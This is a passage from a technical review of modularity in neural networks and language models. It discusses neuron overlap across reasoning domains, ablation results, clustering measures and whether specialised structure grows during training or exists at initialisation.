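Zhang and colleagues then trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 5,000. The proportion of functional experts rose quickly to a high level and stayed roughly there, although it fluctuated a lot in Switch Transformer at around 20,000 steps.

They also ranked the experts by how well they predicted each test's answers and correlated the rankings between neighbouring checkpoints. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15 per cent of training, while rankings of single neurons took until about 75 per cent to stabilise. The researchers conclude that groups of neurons in a transformer take on their functions first, and the roles of individual neurons are refined later.

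An expert's score averages over many neurons, so it should be steadier than a single neuron's score even if the grouping is meaningless. The researchers tested random groups for comparison, and these stabilised more slowly than the real experts. For T5, the groups come from the last checkpoint, so the curves show when the final arrangement began to hold. This analysis would miss any different groups that formed early in training and later disappeared.

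Larger and newer models show a similar contrast between experts and neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer, so two random sets would overlap by about 6 per cent. Sets from different texts in the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, and sets from different domains by 15 to 24 per cent. During pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the neuron rankings kept changing while the expert rankings were more stable.

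### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

Han and colleagues ask whether language models without built-in experts use separate neurons for the four kinds of thinking that have their own networks in the human brain. Of their 46 tasks, eight test language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. The six models come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, have 24 to 123 billion parameters, and were all further trained to follow instructions.

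Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different right answers. One arithmetic pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In a grammatical pair, "The keys on the table" needs "are" and "The key on the table" needs "is". In a social pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model must identify how he feels. The researchers keep only the pairs for which a model gets both versions right, and they drop a task for any model that gets both right on fewer than 60 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

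The direct way to find out whether a neuron matters is to run the model on one version, give the neuron the activation it has on the other version, and see how far the answer shifts. These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each, so testing them one at a time on every pair is impractical. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them together:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

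The bracket is the difference in neuron $i$'s activation between the two versions. $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's score for the right answer to the original minus its score for the right answer to the alternative, and the derivative is how much $\mathcal{L}$ changes per unit change in the activation.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and that raising its activation by 1 increases the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its attribution is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The attribution is zero for a neuron that detects the plural just as well but has no influence on the verb, and for one that strongly favours "are" but is equally active in both versions. The formula assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which can be wrong for large changes, so the researchers check the results by ablation.

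They measure each neuron's attribution at the last position before the answer, sum it over all the pairs in a task, and select the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. This gives 1,311 neurons per task in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

### Overlap and ablation

For each pair of tasks, the researchers divide the number of neurons in both tasks' sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averages 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Same-domain overlap is higher in all six models and all four domains.

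In the smallest model, where each task has 1,311 important neurons, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks from the same domain share about 300 of them. An overlap of 3.0 per cent means that two tasks from different domains share about 75, whereas random sets would share one or two. The overlap between domains is so far above chance partly because the important neurons for all four domains sit mainly in the same middle and late layers. On this evidence the groups are real but loose, since even two tasks from the same domain share less than a quarter of their important neurons.

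Han and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four clusters based only on the overlaps, then compared the clusters with the four domains. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of tasks are together in both groupings or apart in both, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. Their score was 0.78, so the clusters match the domains well, although the researchers chose the number of clusters in advance.

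The ablation test replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did a different task. The replacements were the misleading activations those neurons would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 per cent when they did not.

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy lost in the same domain (%) | Accuracy lost in other domains (%) |
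|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language has the clearest separation. The result for social reasoning is in the same direction but is not statistically significant. Formal reasoning also dominates the average, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. If the four domains counted equally, the same-domain loss would be about 19 per cent. Eight of the formal reasoning tasks are variants of each other, such as the same sums written in digits and in words. One would expect variants to share neurons even if formal reasoning as a whole is not a module.

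The pattern is the same across ablation methods, but the size of the effect varies. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the activations of the formal-reasoning neurons with misleading ones lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 per cent. Replacing them with their averages lowered it by 8.0 per cent, and setting them to zero lowered it by 6.2 per cent. The researchers say that using misleading activations, their main method, pushes the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing information. The smaller numbers are a better guide to how much the model loses without these neurons.

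In one example, the same model had to explain how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from a fresh one. Without its top language neurons, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Without its top physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached the wrong conclusions.

### Could something else produce the groups?

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which helps check whether the tasks would fall into these groups in any network. The model solved 77 per cent of the language pairs but only 3 per cent of the formal, 5 per cent of the physical and 9 per cent of the social ones. The last three scores are below the guessing rate because the model usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its same-domain overlap was 2.67 times its cross-domain overlap, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the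 large models. Most of this came from the language tasks, without which the ratio fell to 1.57.

The comparison with GPT-2 is good evidence that the tasks and the method do not produce the full pattern by themselves. It is weaker evidence about development, because GPT-2 is a finished model that differs from the others in size, training data and instruction training, so the comparison cannot show what happens as one model learns. The method could also miss specialised neurons in a model that barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem, because that model's attributions contain little information about how it reasons.

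Shared vocabulary could also explain why the tasks group together, since physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. To test this, the researchers clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Word counts gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.12, averaged word meanings 0.36 and a model trained to compare sentences 0.39, all far below 0.78. In a regression, two tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, by 0.47 standard deviations after controlling for word meanings but by only 0.14 after controlling for sentence meanings.

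None of these controls deals directly with format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by the question, and all the arithmetic tasks end in a number. Zhou and colleagues found that format has a large effect on which neurons matter. The top neurons overlapped by about 35 per cent between multiple-choice and free-text problems of the same kind, compared with 61 to 67 per cent between samples in the same format. Their measure and models differ from Han and colleagues', but the result suggests that some of the overlap within Han and colleagues' domains comes from format. Giving problems from all four domains the same template and kinds of answer would test this.

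The top 0.1 per cent is also a very small part of a network. The researchers repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. They averaged the overlaps over all six models and measured accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons chosen per task (%) | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Accuracy lost, same domain (%) | Accuracy lost, other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
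| 0.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference is statistically significant at every cut-off, but it shrinks quickly. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more for purely mathematical reasons. This explains only part of the change, since random sets of 5 per cent would overlap by about 2.6 per cent and the cross-domain figure is 10.2 per cent. In the ablations, disabling the top 5 per cent of neurons for tasks in one domain also lowers performance on the others by 16.6 per cent, so beyond a small specialised core, the domains rely on many of the same neurons.

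Many of the 46 tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner, and the researchers describe their assignment of tasks to brain networks as well-motivated hypotheses.

### Modules made of whole weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied much larger parts of language models and found no match with human categories. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, they use "module" for a whole block of weights, such as one of the matrices in an attention or feed-forward layer. They pruned three related models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each block survived. ChatGPT 3.5 listed the cognitive skills that each question required. They combined these lists with the pruning results to link skills to blocks and search for communities among both.

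Each community of blocks had its own mix of skills, but the communities of skills did not match standard categories such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition at any level of pruning. Fine-tuning only the community relevant to a set of questions did not give clearly better accuracy than fine-tuning the same number of random blocks, and fine-tuning everything worked best. The researchers compare this arrangement to the brains of birds and small mammals, which they describe as having specialised regions that depend heavily on exchange with each other, and contrast it with the more strongly localised human brain.

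This result probably doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who found neurons for all four domains side by side in the same layers. A block of weights contains many thousands of neurons, so a method that treats the block as one piece could not detect divisions inside it. The study also links skills to blocks only indirectly, through the question sets, so two skills that the same sets require will appear to use the same blocks even if the model handles them separately. The study is good evidence against human-like specialisation at the level of whole blocks, but it provides little evidence about individual neurons.

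### Communities found without choosing tasks

Han and colleagues chose in advance which tasks to compare, whereas Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, derived groups of neurons from the model's behaviour on ordinary text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical writing. For each prompt, they found the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted next word, measuring influence as a neuron's activation multiplied by its gradient.

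They then built a graph in which two neurons have a strong connection if they appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Without this correction, a neuron that matters for most prompts would seem related to everything. The chance term in $Q$ has the same purpose. They divided the graph into communities with a standard algorithm and kept those with at most 128 neurons.

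They tested the communities on new prompts by measuring how far the model's predicted probabilities moved. To pass on a prompt, a community had to meet three conditions in the same layer or set of layers:

- Disabling its neurons changes the prediction substantially.
- Disabling all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers, except a few that are active on almost everything, leaves the prediction nearly intact.
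- Disabling the community along with those other neurons changes the prediction substantially, which shows that the layers matter for this prompt.

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It consists of six of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers it spans. Disabling these six usually changed the prediction a great deal, while keeping them and disabling nearly all the others in those layers usually preserved it. The six are partly interchangeable. With the rest of those layers already disabled, removing any one of the six made almost no difference, and the prediction got much worse only when several were removed. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore have made all six look unimportant.

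Communities passed the tests on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts. On 8.7 per cent, a single community passed for at least four layers together, and on 3.3 per cent, for at least twelve. In a smaller run, the real communities covered 9.9 per cent of prompts, and communities with their neurons shuffled within each layer covered 2.9 per cent, so chance explains some of the coverage but not most of it. Passing is also a limited result, because the community accounts only for what certain layers contribute, while the attention heads and all the other layers keep working normally.

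The other nine tenths of prompts may depend on larger or more diffuse groups, or on groups that the method missed. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last position in each prompt, so they could not find a group whose neurons work at different positions. The algorithm also put each neuron in only one community at each setting, though a neuron may well belong to several.

Most of the communities do something very narrow. According to a language model that labelled them, 42 per cent complete common phrases such as "each other", and about 20 per cent adjust the probability of particular words. Only 4 per cent retrieve information or compute, including an eight-neuron community for addition. The labels are only a rough guide, but these communities are much smaller units than the domains Han and colleagues found, such as formal and social reasoning. Those domains may be collections of such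 communities, or they may have an organisation of their own. Testing whether the communities active in arithmetic are also active together in logic and code would help to show which is right.

### Specialised groups and growth

Han and colleagues, Bhandari and colleagues, and Shilov and colleagues studied models after training. Together, their results are good evidence that trained language models contain small groups of neurons with fairly specific jobs. The results do not show when the groups formed or whether they became more separate during training. Shilov and colleagues speculate that small dedicated groups reduce interference between frequent computations, but they did not investigate training.

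The evidence for growth comes mainly from the earlier transformer study. Untrained networks had almost no functional experts in random groups, while trained networks had many. Most of the increase came early in training, but the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so there are few measurements from the period of fastest change. *TopK Language Models* (2025) adds evidence about single neurons. In a 24-layer model, the most selective neurons responded to a narrower range of words and meanings as training went on, and one neuron gradually became specialised for the concept "work". However, that model limits how many neurons in a layer can be active at once, which may encourage specialisation, and a more selective neuron does not necessarily belong to a group.

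The neuron rankings that Zhou and colleagues followed kept shifting during pre-training, but this alone doesn't show that modularity grew, because neurons can change rank while the division between domains stays as sharp as before. After pre-training, the rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.997 to 0.998 between neighbouring checkpoints. If models without built-in experts behave the same way, the groups in Han and colleagues' instruction-trained models probably formed before the instruction training.

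Han and colleagues' method is hard to apply to the start of training because it requires a model that can already solve the problems. Groups could therefore seem to appear when the model becomes good enough to test. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) nevertheless applies the method unmodified to the earliest steps of training. To separate growth in the groups from growth in ability, researchers would need to select the neurons again at every checkpoint, including the untrained network, and compare related with unrelated tasks that the model solves equally well at that checkpoint.

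## The view that modular structure is weak or present before learning

There are three reasons to doubt that training builds modules. A network may devote separate weights to separate inputs rather than to separate functions. The clusters in an ordinary network may interact too much to count as modules. Some of the structure in a trained network may have existed before training.

### Specialisation without reuse

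For Csordás and colleagues, a modular network should use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights whenever it performs the same function (reuse). Reuse is a large part of what engineers mean by a module. A program with one multiplication routine can call it for both $a \times b$ and $(c+d) \times e$, so any improvement to the routine helps in both places. A network with a separate multiplier for each place has to learn multiplication twice, each time from only some of the examples. The two multipliers would look like two modules in an ablation test, although they do the same job.

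Their method, as described earlier, freezes a trained network and looks for the few weights it needs for one task. Each weight $w_i$ gets a score $l_i$, which sets the probability $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$ of keeping that weight. The probability starts at 0.9, and training then changes the scores to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The first term is the network's error on the task using only the kept weights. The second pushes every score down, so a weight is kept only if removing it would increase the error. At the end, the researchers keep the weights whose probability is above one half. They never rescale a weight, because that could change what the network computes. They can then run the network with only the selected weights, or invert the mask and run it with only the others.

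To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. Both operations shared the same input and output units. To test reuse, they trained networks on two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own input and output units. They used a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory carries over from step to step.

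With only its addition weights, the feedforward network added perfectly and got no multiplications right. It mostly added even when the input specified multiplication. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than at the input and output. The researchers conclude that networks specialise to some extent. The two additions shared few weights, although one adder could have done both.

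The results with inverted masks complicate the first conclusion. The table shows accuracy after removing the weights selected for one task. Guessing would give about 1 per cent.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that task (%) | Accuracy on the other task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | $a+b$ | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | $c+d$ | 21 | 92 |
| LSTM | $a+b$ | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | $c+d$ | 2 | 99 |
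| Feedforward | Addition | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17 | 20 |
| LSTM | Addition | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2 | 1 |

The networks use almost entirely separate weights when they perform the same function twice, but the weights for two different functions separate poorly. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. This is a problem for any study that treats a clean dissociation as evidence of functional modules, since two tasks may dissociate only because their inputs arrive in different places.

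The researchers checked that the method can detect sharing. When they copied the input and output weights of one addition to the other, making the two indistinguishable to the hidden layers, the masks for the two additions shared almost all their hidden-layer weights. But a mask identifies only one set of weights that can perform an addition. When they removed one addition's weights from the hidden layers and left the input and output layers intact, the network still scored about 90 per cent on both additions, so it apparently contained redundant circuits for addition.

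The lack of reuse extends beyond arithmetic. The researchers trained a network on 11 digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. Each new task shared less than 20 per cent of its weights with earlier ones until the network ran out of free weights, although a new first layer could have undone each scrambling and let every task use the same later layers. In another experiment, networks learned to translate a full set of commands, such as "jump twice", into moves. Masks trained without certain combinations removed weights that those combinations needed, even though the remaining commands covered all the rules. The penalty on keeping weights may contribute to this result, since it favours any shortcut that handles the remaining commands with fewer weights.

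In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing the weights needed only for one class lowered accuracy on that class by 40 to 60 per cent and barely affected the others. Hod and colleagues found almost no specialisation by class in their weight clusters. The results are compatible because the first experiment used masks to search for weights that serve a class, while Hod and colleagues formed their clusters from connection strength alone.

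Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse weights because moving data is hard. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network must bring the pairs to the same place in the same form, then send each sum to the right output. It can move data only through its weights, which usually change the data's form as well.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, object that the earlier study never looked for general operations, such as "repeat", inside these tasks. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In the other three, one shape was inside another and touching it, so the rule combined two simpler rules, "inside" and "contact". For each simpler rule, they trained a mask to select the weights that compute it. If the network computes the two rules separately, the "inside" weights alone should do better on images that break the inside rule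 than on images that break the contact rule, and removing those weights should have the opposite effect.

They found this pattern in most of their image networks and in a small language model that did a similar task with sentences, although the separation was often incomplete. One network appeared to detect contact with a small, separable group of weights but to count shapes more diffusely. But three of the results did not differ significantly from those for randomly initialised models, so the method can produce some of this pattern without learning. Pretraining made the separation more reliable in the language model but not in the image networks. The results are modest evidence that modules grow with training, but they provide little evidence about reuse because each network learned only one combined task.

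Studies of circuits, the small subnetworks that account for one behaviour, give more direct evidence of reuse in larger language models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for working out which of two people a sentence refers to and one for naming the colour of an object in a list. The circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites this as proof that reuse can occur, but warns against assuming it elsewhere. It also notes that tasks with the same answer format may share the units that produce answers rather than the units used for reasoning.

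Arithmetic is a good test because the same sum can be written in digits or in words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared the top 1 per cent of units for each format in each of 13 models. On the measure that Han and colleagues use, the overlap averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, while random sets would overlap by about 0.005. At 0.145, the two sets share about a quarter of their units. Models with more overlap were also more accurate on sums in English ($r = 0.75$) and Spanish ($r = 0.58$), but the relationship was not significant in Italian.

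*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that the most important neurons form a compact core shared by symbols, code and word problems, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format. Language models therefore reuse some arithmetic neurons across formats, more than the small networks studied by Csordás and colleagues would suggest. They also specialise by task, since *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that arithmetic circuits are mostly separate from those for purely linguistic tasks, though it cautions that low overlap does not prove that two circuits work independently.

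Researchers could test whether reuse grows by disabling, at many checkpoints, the units for sums written in digits. They would then measure how much the model's performance drops on the same sums written in words and on an unrelated task with the same answer format. If the model comes to reuse an arithmetic module, the drop on the worded sums should grow over training while the drop on the other task stays small.

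### Clusters that are barely separate

A network could also have clusters that are too entangled to study separately. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into $k$ groups, pair each input group with an output group, and calculate the share of squared weight that stays within the pairs:

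$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

$C$ is 1 when no weight crosses between clusters, and about $1/k$ when the $k$ clusters are equal in size and unrelated to the weights. Squaring the weights makes large ones count for more. Unlike $Q$, $C$ does not subtract a chance term, so a score has to be compared with $1/k$.

In an ordinary convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering into two groups gave a $C$ of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. The researchers then trained networks to be more modular by changing the loss to

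$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets how much separation counts. They did not need to find natural clusters first. They assigned the neurons to equal blocks in order, and training moved the weights into those blocks.

The table shows their results for the small model Pythia-70m before and after two epochs of fine-tuning with the added term.

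| Number of clusters | Chance ($1/k$) | Ordinary model | After fine-tuning for separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The size of the gap suggests that ordinary training does little to keep a network's clusters separate. Separation doesn't always hurt performance. A one-layer transformer learned to add modulo 113 perfectly with every component fully separated, but a Gemma model fine-tuned for separation on chemistry questions did worse than an ordinary one. Filan and colleagues had earlier made multilayer perceptrons more clustered with little loss of accuracy, both by adding a penalty during training and by starting from clustered weights.

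The scores for the ordinary Pythia model are probably too low. For any $k$ input groups and $k$ output groups, there are $k$ ways of pairing them in rotation, and together these cover every connection exactly once. Their scores therefore add up to 1 and average $1/k$, so the best pairing cannot score below $1/k$. The ordinary model's scores with four, six and eight clusters are slightly below $1/k$, so a better pairing of the same groups exists. The published algorithm clusters the input and output neurons separately and does not match the groups to each other. It is unknown how much higher the scores would be with the best pairing.

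More importantly, Golechha and colleagues compare trained networks with $1/k$ rather than with untrained or shuffled networks. Their results show that trained networks are not very modular, but not whether training made them more or less modular. Low modularity after training is compatible with the modest growth Filan and colleagues measured, since a network can become more modular and still be only weakly modular.

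Adding a training term that forces the clusters apart did not make them specialise more. In the CIFAR-10 networks, some clusters became both necessary and sufficient for a class, such as trucks, but this also happened without the term. In Gemma, the clusters hardly specialised by type of chemistry question, with or without the term. Other evidence also indicates that building in structure does not guarantee specialisation.

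Separation did make circuits smaller. The circuits that remained after pruning everything a CIFAR-10 class did not need had, on average, 61 per cent more parameters in the ordinary network than in the separated one. The connections between clusters make up less than 0.4 per cent of the network, so losing them cannot explain the difference. The separated network seems to organise its computation differently, even though its clusters are no more specialised by class.

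None of this rules out smaller functional modules. The measure divides a layer into a few large groups, so it would miss the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for choosing a word after "an". Those neurons could serve a specific function even if most of their connection weight links them to the rest of the network. To test whether large clusters separate during training, researchers would need to calculate $C$ at initialisation and at later checkpoints, using the best pairing and shuffled weights as a control each time.

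### Structure at step 0

*Pre-carved Niches* claims that the division between tasks exists before training. The study trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 98,304 feed-forward neurons, from scratch and applied attribution patching after every step. It used 14 tasks from Han and colleagues' set, of which eight tested language, four physical reasoning and two social reasoning. For each task, it selected the top 1 per cent of neurons, or 983. The overlap between two tasks is the share of these neurons that they have in common.

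The main result concerns two grammar tasks in which the model must choose a noun that agrees with a word such as "this" or "these". One task uses regular nouns, such as "book", and the other uses irregular nouns, such as "child". At step 0, with random weights, the two tasks shared 15.3 per cent of their neurons, 3.6 times the study's baseline of 4.2 per cent. In a second training run, the overlap was almost the same at step 1.

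This structure is real but may not reflect grammar. A neuron can get a high attribution only if its activation changes between the two versions of a prompt. In both tasks, the prompt ends with "this" in one version and "these" in the other, or a similar pair. Any neuron that reacts differently to those words will show a large change in both tasks, which makes it more likely to rank near the top in both. A random network can therefore produce overlap from the shared text. The similarity between runs fits this explanation, because both runs use the same text.

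A third grammar task, in which an adjective comes between "these" and the noun, supports it. Both versions of the prompt therefore end with the same word. The study found that no first-layer neuron had any attribution in this task but did not establish why. A likely reason is that Pythia's first-layer feed-forward neurons receive only the current word, so their activations cannot differ when that word is the same in both versions. However, inserting a random word in the same place did not remove the first-layer attribution, which fits this explanation only if the inserted words differed between versions.

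The adjective task also makes the baseline too low. The baseline is the average of the adjective task's overlap with each of the other two grammar tasks. But 39 to 45 per cent of the neurons selected for those two tasks are in the first layer, where the adjective task has none, so a large part of each set could not overlap. An appendix allows a fairer comparison using Han and colleagues' measure, which gives lower figures. On that measure, the overlap between syntax and physics started at 0.060, against 0.075 for the regular and irregular nouns at step 1. The two nearly identical grammar tasks therefore began with only about 1.3 times as much overlap as tasks from different domains.

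Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found overlap no greater than chance in untrained transformers. Their tests probably shared less text, since most were about the senses of particular words.

#### The rise after training began

The overlap between the two noun tasks stayed at 13 to 16 per cent for the first 17 steps of one run. It jumped by 6.7 percentage points between steps 18 and 19, then moved between 24 and 44 per cent. It jumped by another 15.4 points between steps 79 and 80, and after that it stayed between 53 and 61 per cent. The other run had similar jumps at steps 23 to 25 and 74 to 75. By step 85, the overlap was about 3.5 times its value at step 0.

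Overlap between domains also rose, from 0.060 to 0.178 for syntax and physics. The overlap between the noun tasks rose from 0.075 to about 0.37 on the same scale over the main period of measurement. If the two sets of figures cover the same steps, the noun tasks' overlap grew from about 1.3 to about 2.1 times the overlap between syntax and physics. This relative increase is the study's best evidence for growing modularity, because it accounts for the general rise in overlap. It also suggests that modularity grows with learning, because the model was getting better at the language tasks but not much better at the physical ones. The physical tasks' overlap with each other stayed about the same as their overlap with other domains for nearly the whole period.

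The exact timing of the jumps is less certain. The measurement used one setting on odd steps and another on even steps, so any change from one step to the next combines a change in the network with a change in the setting. The higher overlap afterwards shows that the network changed lastingly, but not that it did so in a single step. The second jump is 20 standard deviations if normal variation is estimated from the first 17 steps, but only about 6 if it is estimated from the whole run. At around step 115, the overlap fell by 15 points and then rose by almost as much, which is unexplained. The learning rate was also increasing throughout, and a constant rate was not tested.

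Even where the pattern of overlap lasted, most of the neurons changed during training. For the three grammar tasks, only 10 to 22 per cent of the neurons selected at step 85 had also been selected at step 1. The two noun tasks shared 518 neurons at step 80, and only 165 of these, about a third, had been shared at step 24. The text describes these 165 as at least 90 per cent of the shared set from step 24 onwards, but the paper's own counts contradict this. "Pre-carved" therefore describes, at most, which tasks overlap.

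The study covers fewer than 200 training steps, while the public Pythia models trained for 143,000, so it does not show whether the pattern lasts. Its main effect also comes from two nearly identical tasks. A growing overlap between regular and irregular nouns may mean that the model is learning one rule and applying it to both, a form of reuse. It does not show that the model is separating grammar from physics or social reasoning. A set of 22 tasks designed to separate grammar from shared wording has not been run. In artificial text, changing the answer words replaced about 85 per cent of the selected neurons, so wording clearly matters. The study is an unreviewed preprint, and some of the records behind it are missing from its archive.

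The results nonetheless support both initial structure and later growth, since the random network already had more overlap between some tasks than others, and the difference grew as the model learned. To separate the effect of wording from that of skill, researchers could compare task pairs that share wording but need different skills with pairs that need the same skill but share no wording, throughout training. If modules develop through learning, overlap should depend on wording at step 0 and increasingly on skill at later checkpoints.

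## Whether the modules depend on how units are compared

Units in a network can be similar because they respond to the same inputs or because they affect the outputs in the same way. In an untrained model, for example, two tasks can share neurons because those neurons respond to the same words, regardless of their effect on the output. If the two kinds of similarity produce different modules in the same network, a report of rising modularity needs to specify which kind was measured. Lange and colleagues tested whether the modules differ by clustering the same units in eight ways.

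### Upstream and downstream similarity

For each hidden layer, the researchers measure how similar every pair of units is, then look for the division of units into groups that gives the highest $Q$, using the similarities in place of connection weights. Upstream similarity measures compare how units respond to inputs, and downstream ones compare how they affect outputs.

| Measure | Family | Two units are similar if |
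|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations rise and fall together across images |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | changes to either affect the same outputs |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | changing one alters how strongly the other affects the error |

For units $i$ and $j$ with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, the first and third are

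$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\right)\left(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\right)\right| \qquad S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{o}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

where $x_1$ to $x_K$ are the test images, $\bar h_i$ is the unit's average activation and $y_o$ is output $o$. Because of the absolute value, two units that always do the opposite of each other count as similar. Each measure also has a normalised version, which stops a few highly variable units from dominating the table, and this makes eight measures in all.

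The search for the best division starts by repeatedly splitting the layer in two, keeping only splits that raise $Q$. It then moves single units between groups, sometimes accepting a slightly lower $Q$ to find a higher one later. The number of groups is not set in advance.

A network with a layer of four units shows how the families can disagree. The network receives two numbers that vary independently, the brightness of a picture's left half ($L$) and right half ($R$). Units A and B each copy $L$, and C and D each copy $R$. The first output adds A and C to give $L + R$. The second subtracts D from B to give $L - R$.

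A and B respond identically, as do C and D, so an upstream measure groups A with B and C with D. But A affects only the sum and B affects only the difference, so their downstream similarity is zero. A downstream measure groups A with C and B with D. Both tables contain two pairs with a similarity of 1 and four with a similarity of 0, so both divisions have $Q = 2(1/2 - 1/4) = 0.5$, the maximum for two groups, even though no pair of units is together in both.

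Which of these divisions ablation supports depends on the tasks chosen. If the tasks are to compute the sum and the difference, removing A and C stops the network from computing the sum but not the difference. If the tasks are to handle pictures lit only on the left and pictures lit only on the right, removing A and B stops it from handling the first kind but not the second. Csordás and colleagues met a similar problem when they found that weight sharing depended on where a task's inputs and outputs were.

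### What the comparison found

The main networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and classified handwritten digits. Lange and colleagues trained nine copies under each of 30 settings: nine strengths of $L_2$ penalty, seven strengths of $L_1$ penalty and 14 rates of dropout between 5 and 70 per cent. They repeated the analysis with 256 units per layer, and again with five layers of 64, training three copies under each of 15 settings for each design. Of the 360 networks, they discarded any that scored below 80 per cent on new digits. For comparison they used 100 untrained networks of each design. An earlier preprint, limited to the first design, used 500.

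They only compared divisions of the same layer in the same network, so any difference had to come from the measure or the search. The search was a real worry, because a table may have several very different divisions with almost equally high scores. They therefore also scored each table using the groups found in the other:

$$T_{AB} = \frac{Q(A, P_B) + Q(B, P_A)}{2}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two similarity tables, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are their best divisions. If the divisions differ only by chance, $T_{AB}$ should be nearly as high as each table's own best score. In the four-unit example, $T_{AB}$ is −0.5 and the best score is 0.5.

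Measures from the same family usually produced similar groups, but the groups differed clearly between families. This held in all three designs, and the transfer test broadly confirmed it. The researchers had expected all eight measures to agree. They report agreement in colour-coded charts rather than numbers, so the size of the gap is hard to compare with other work.

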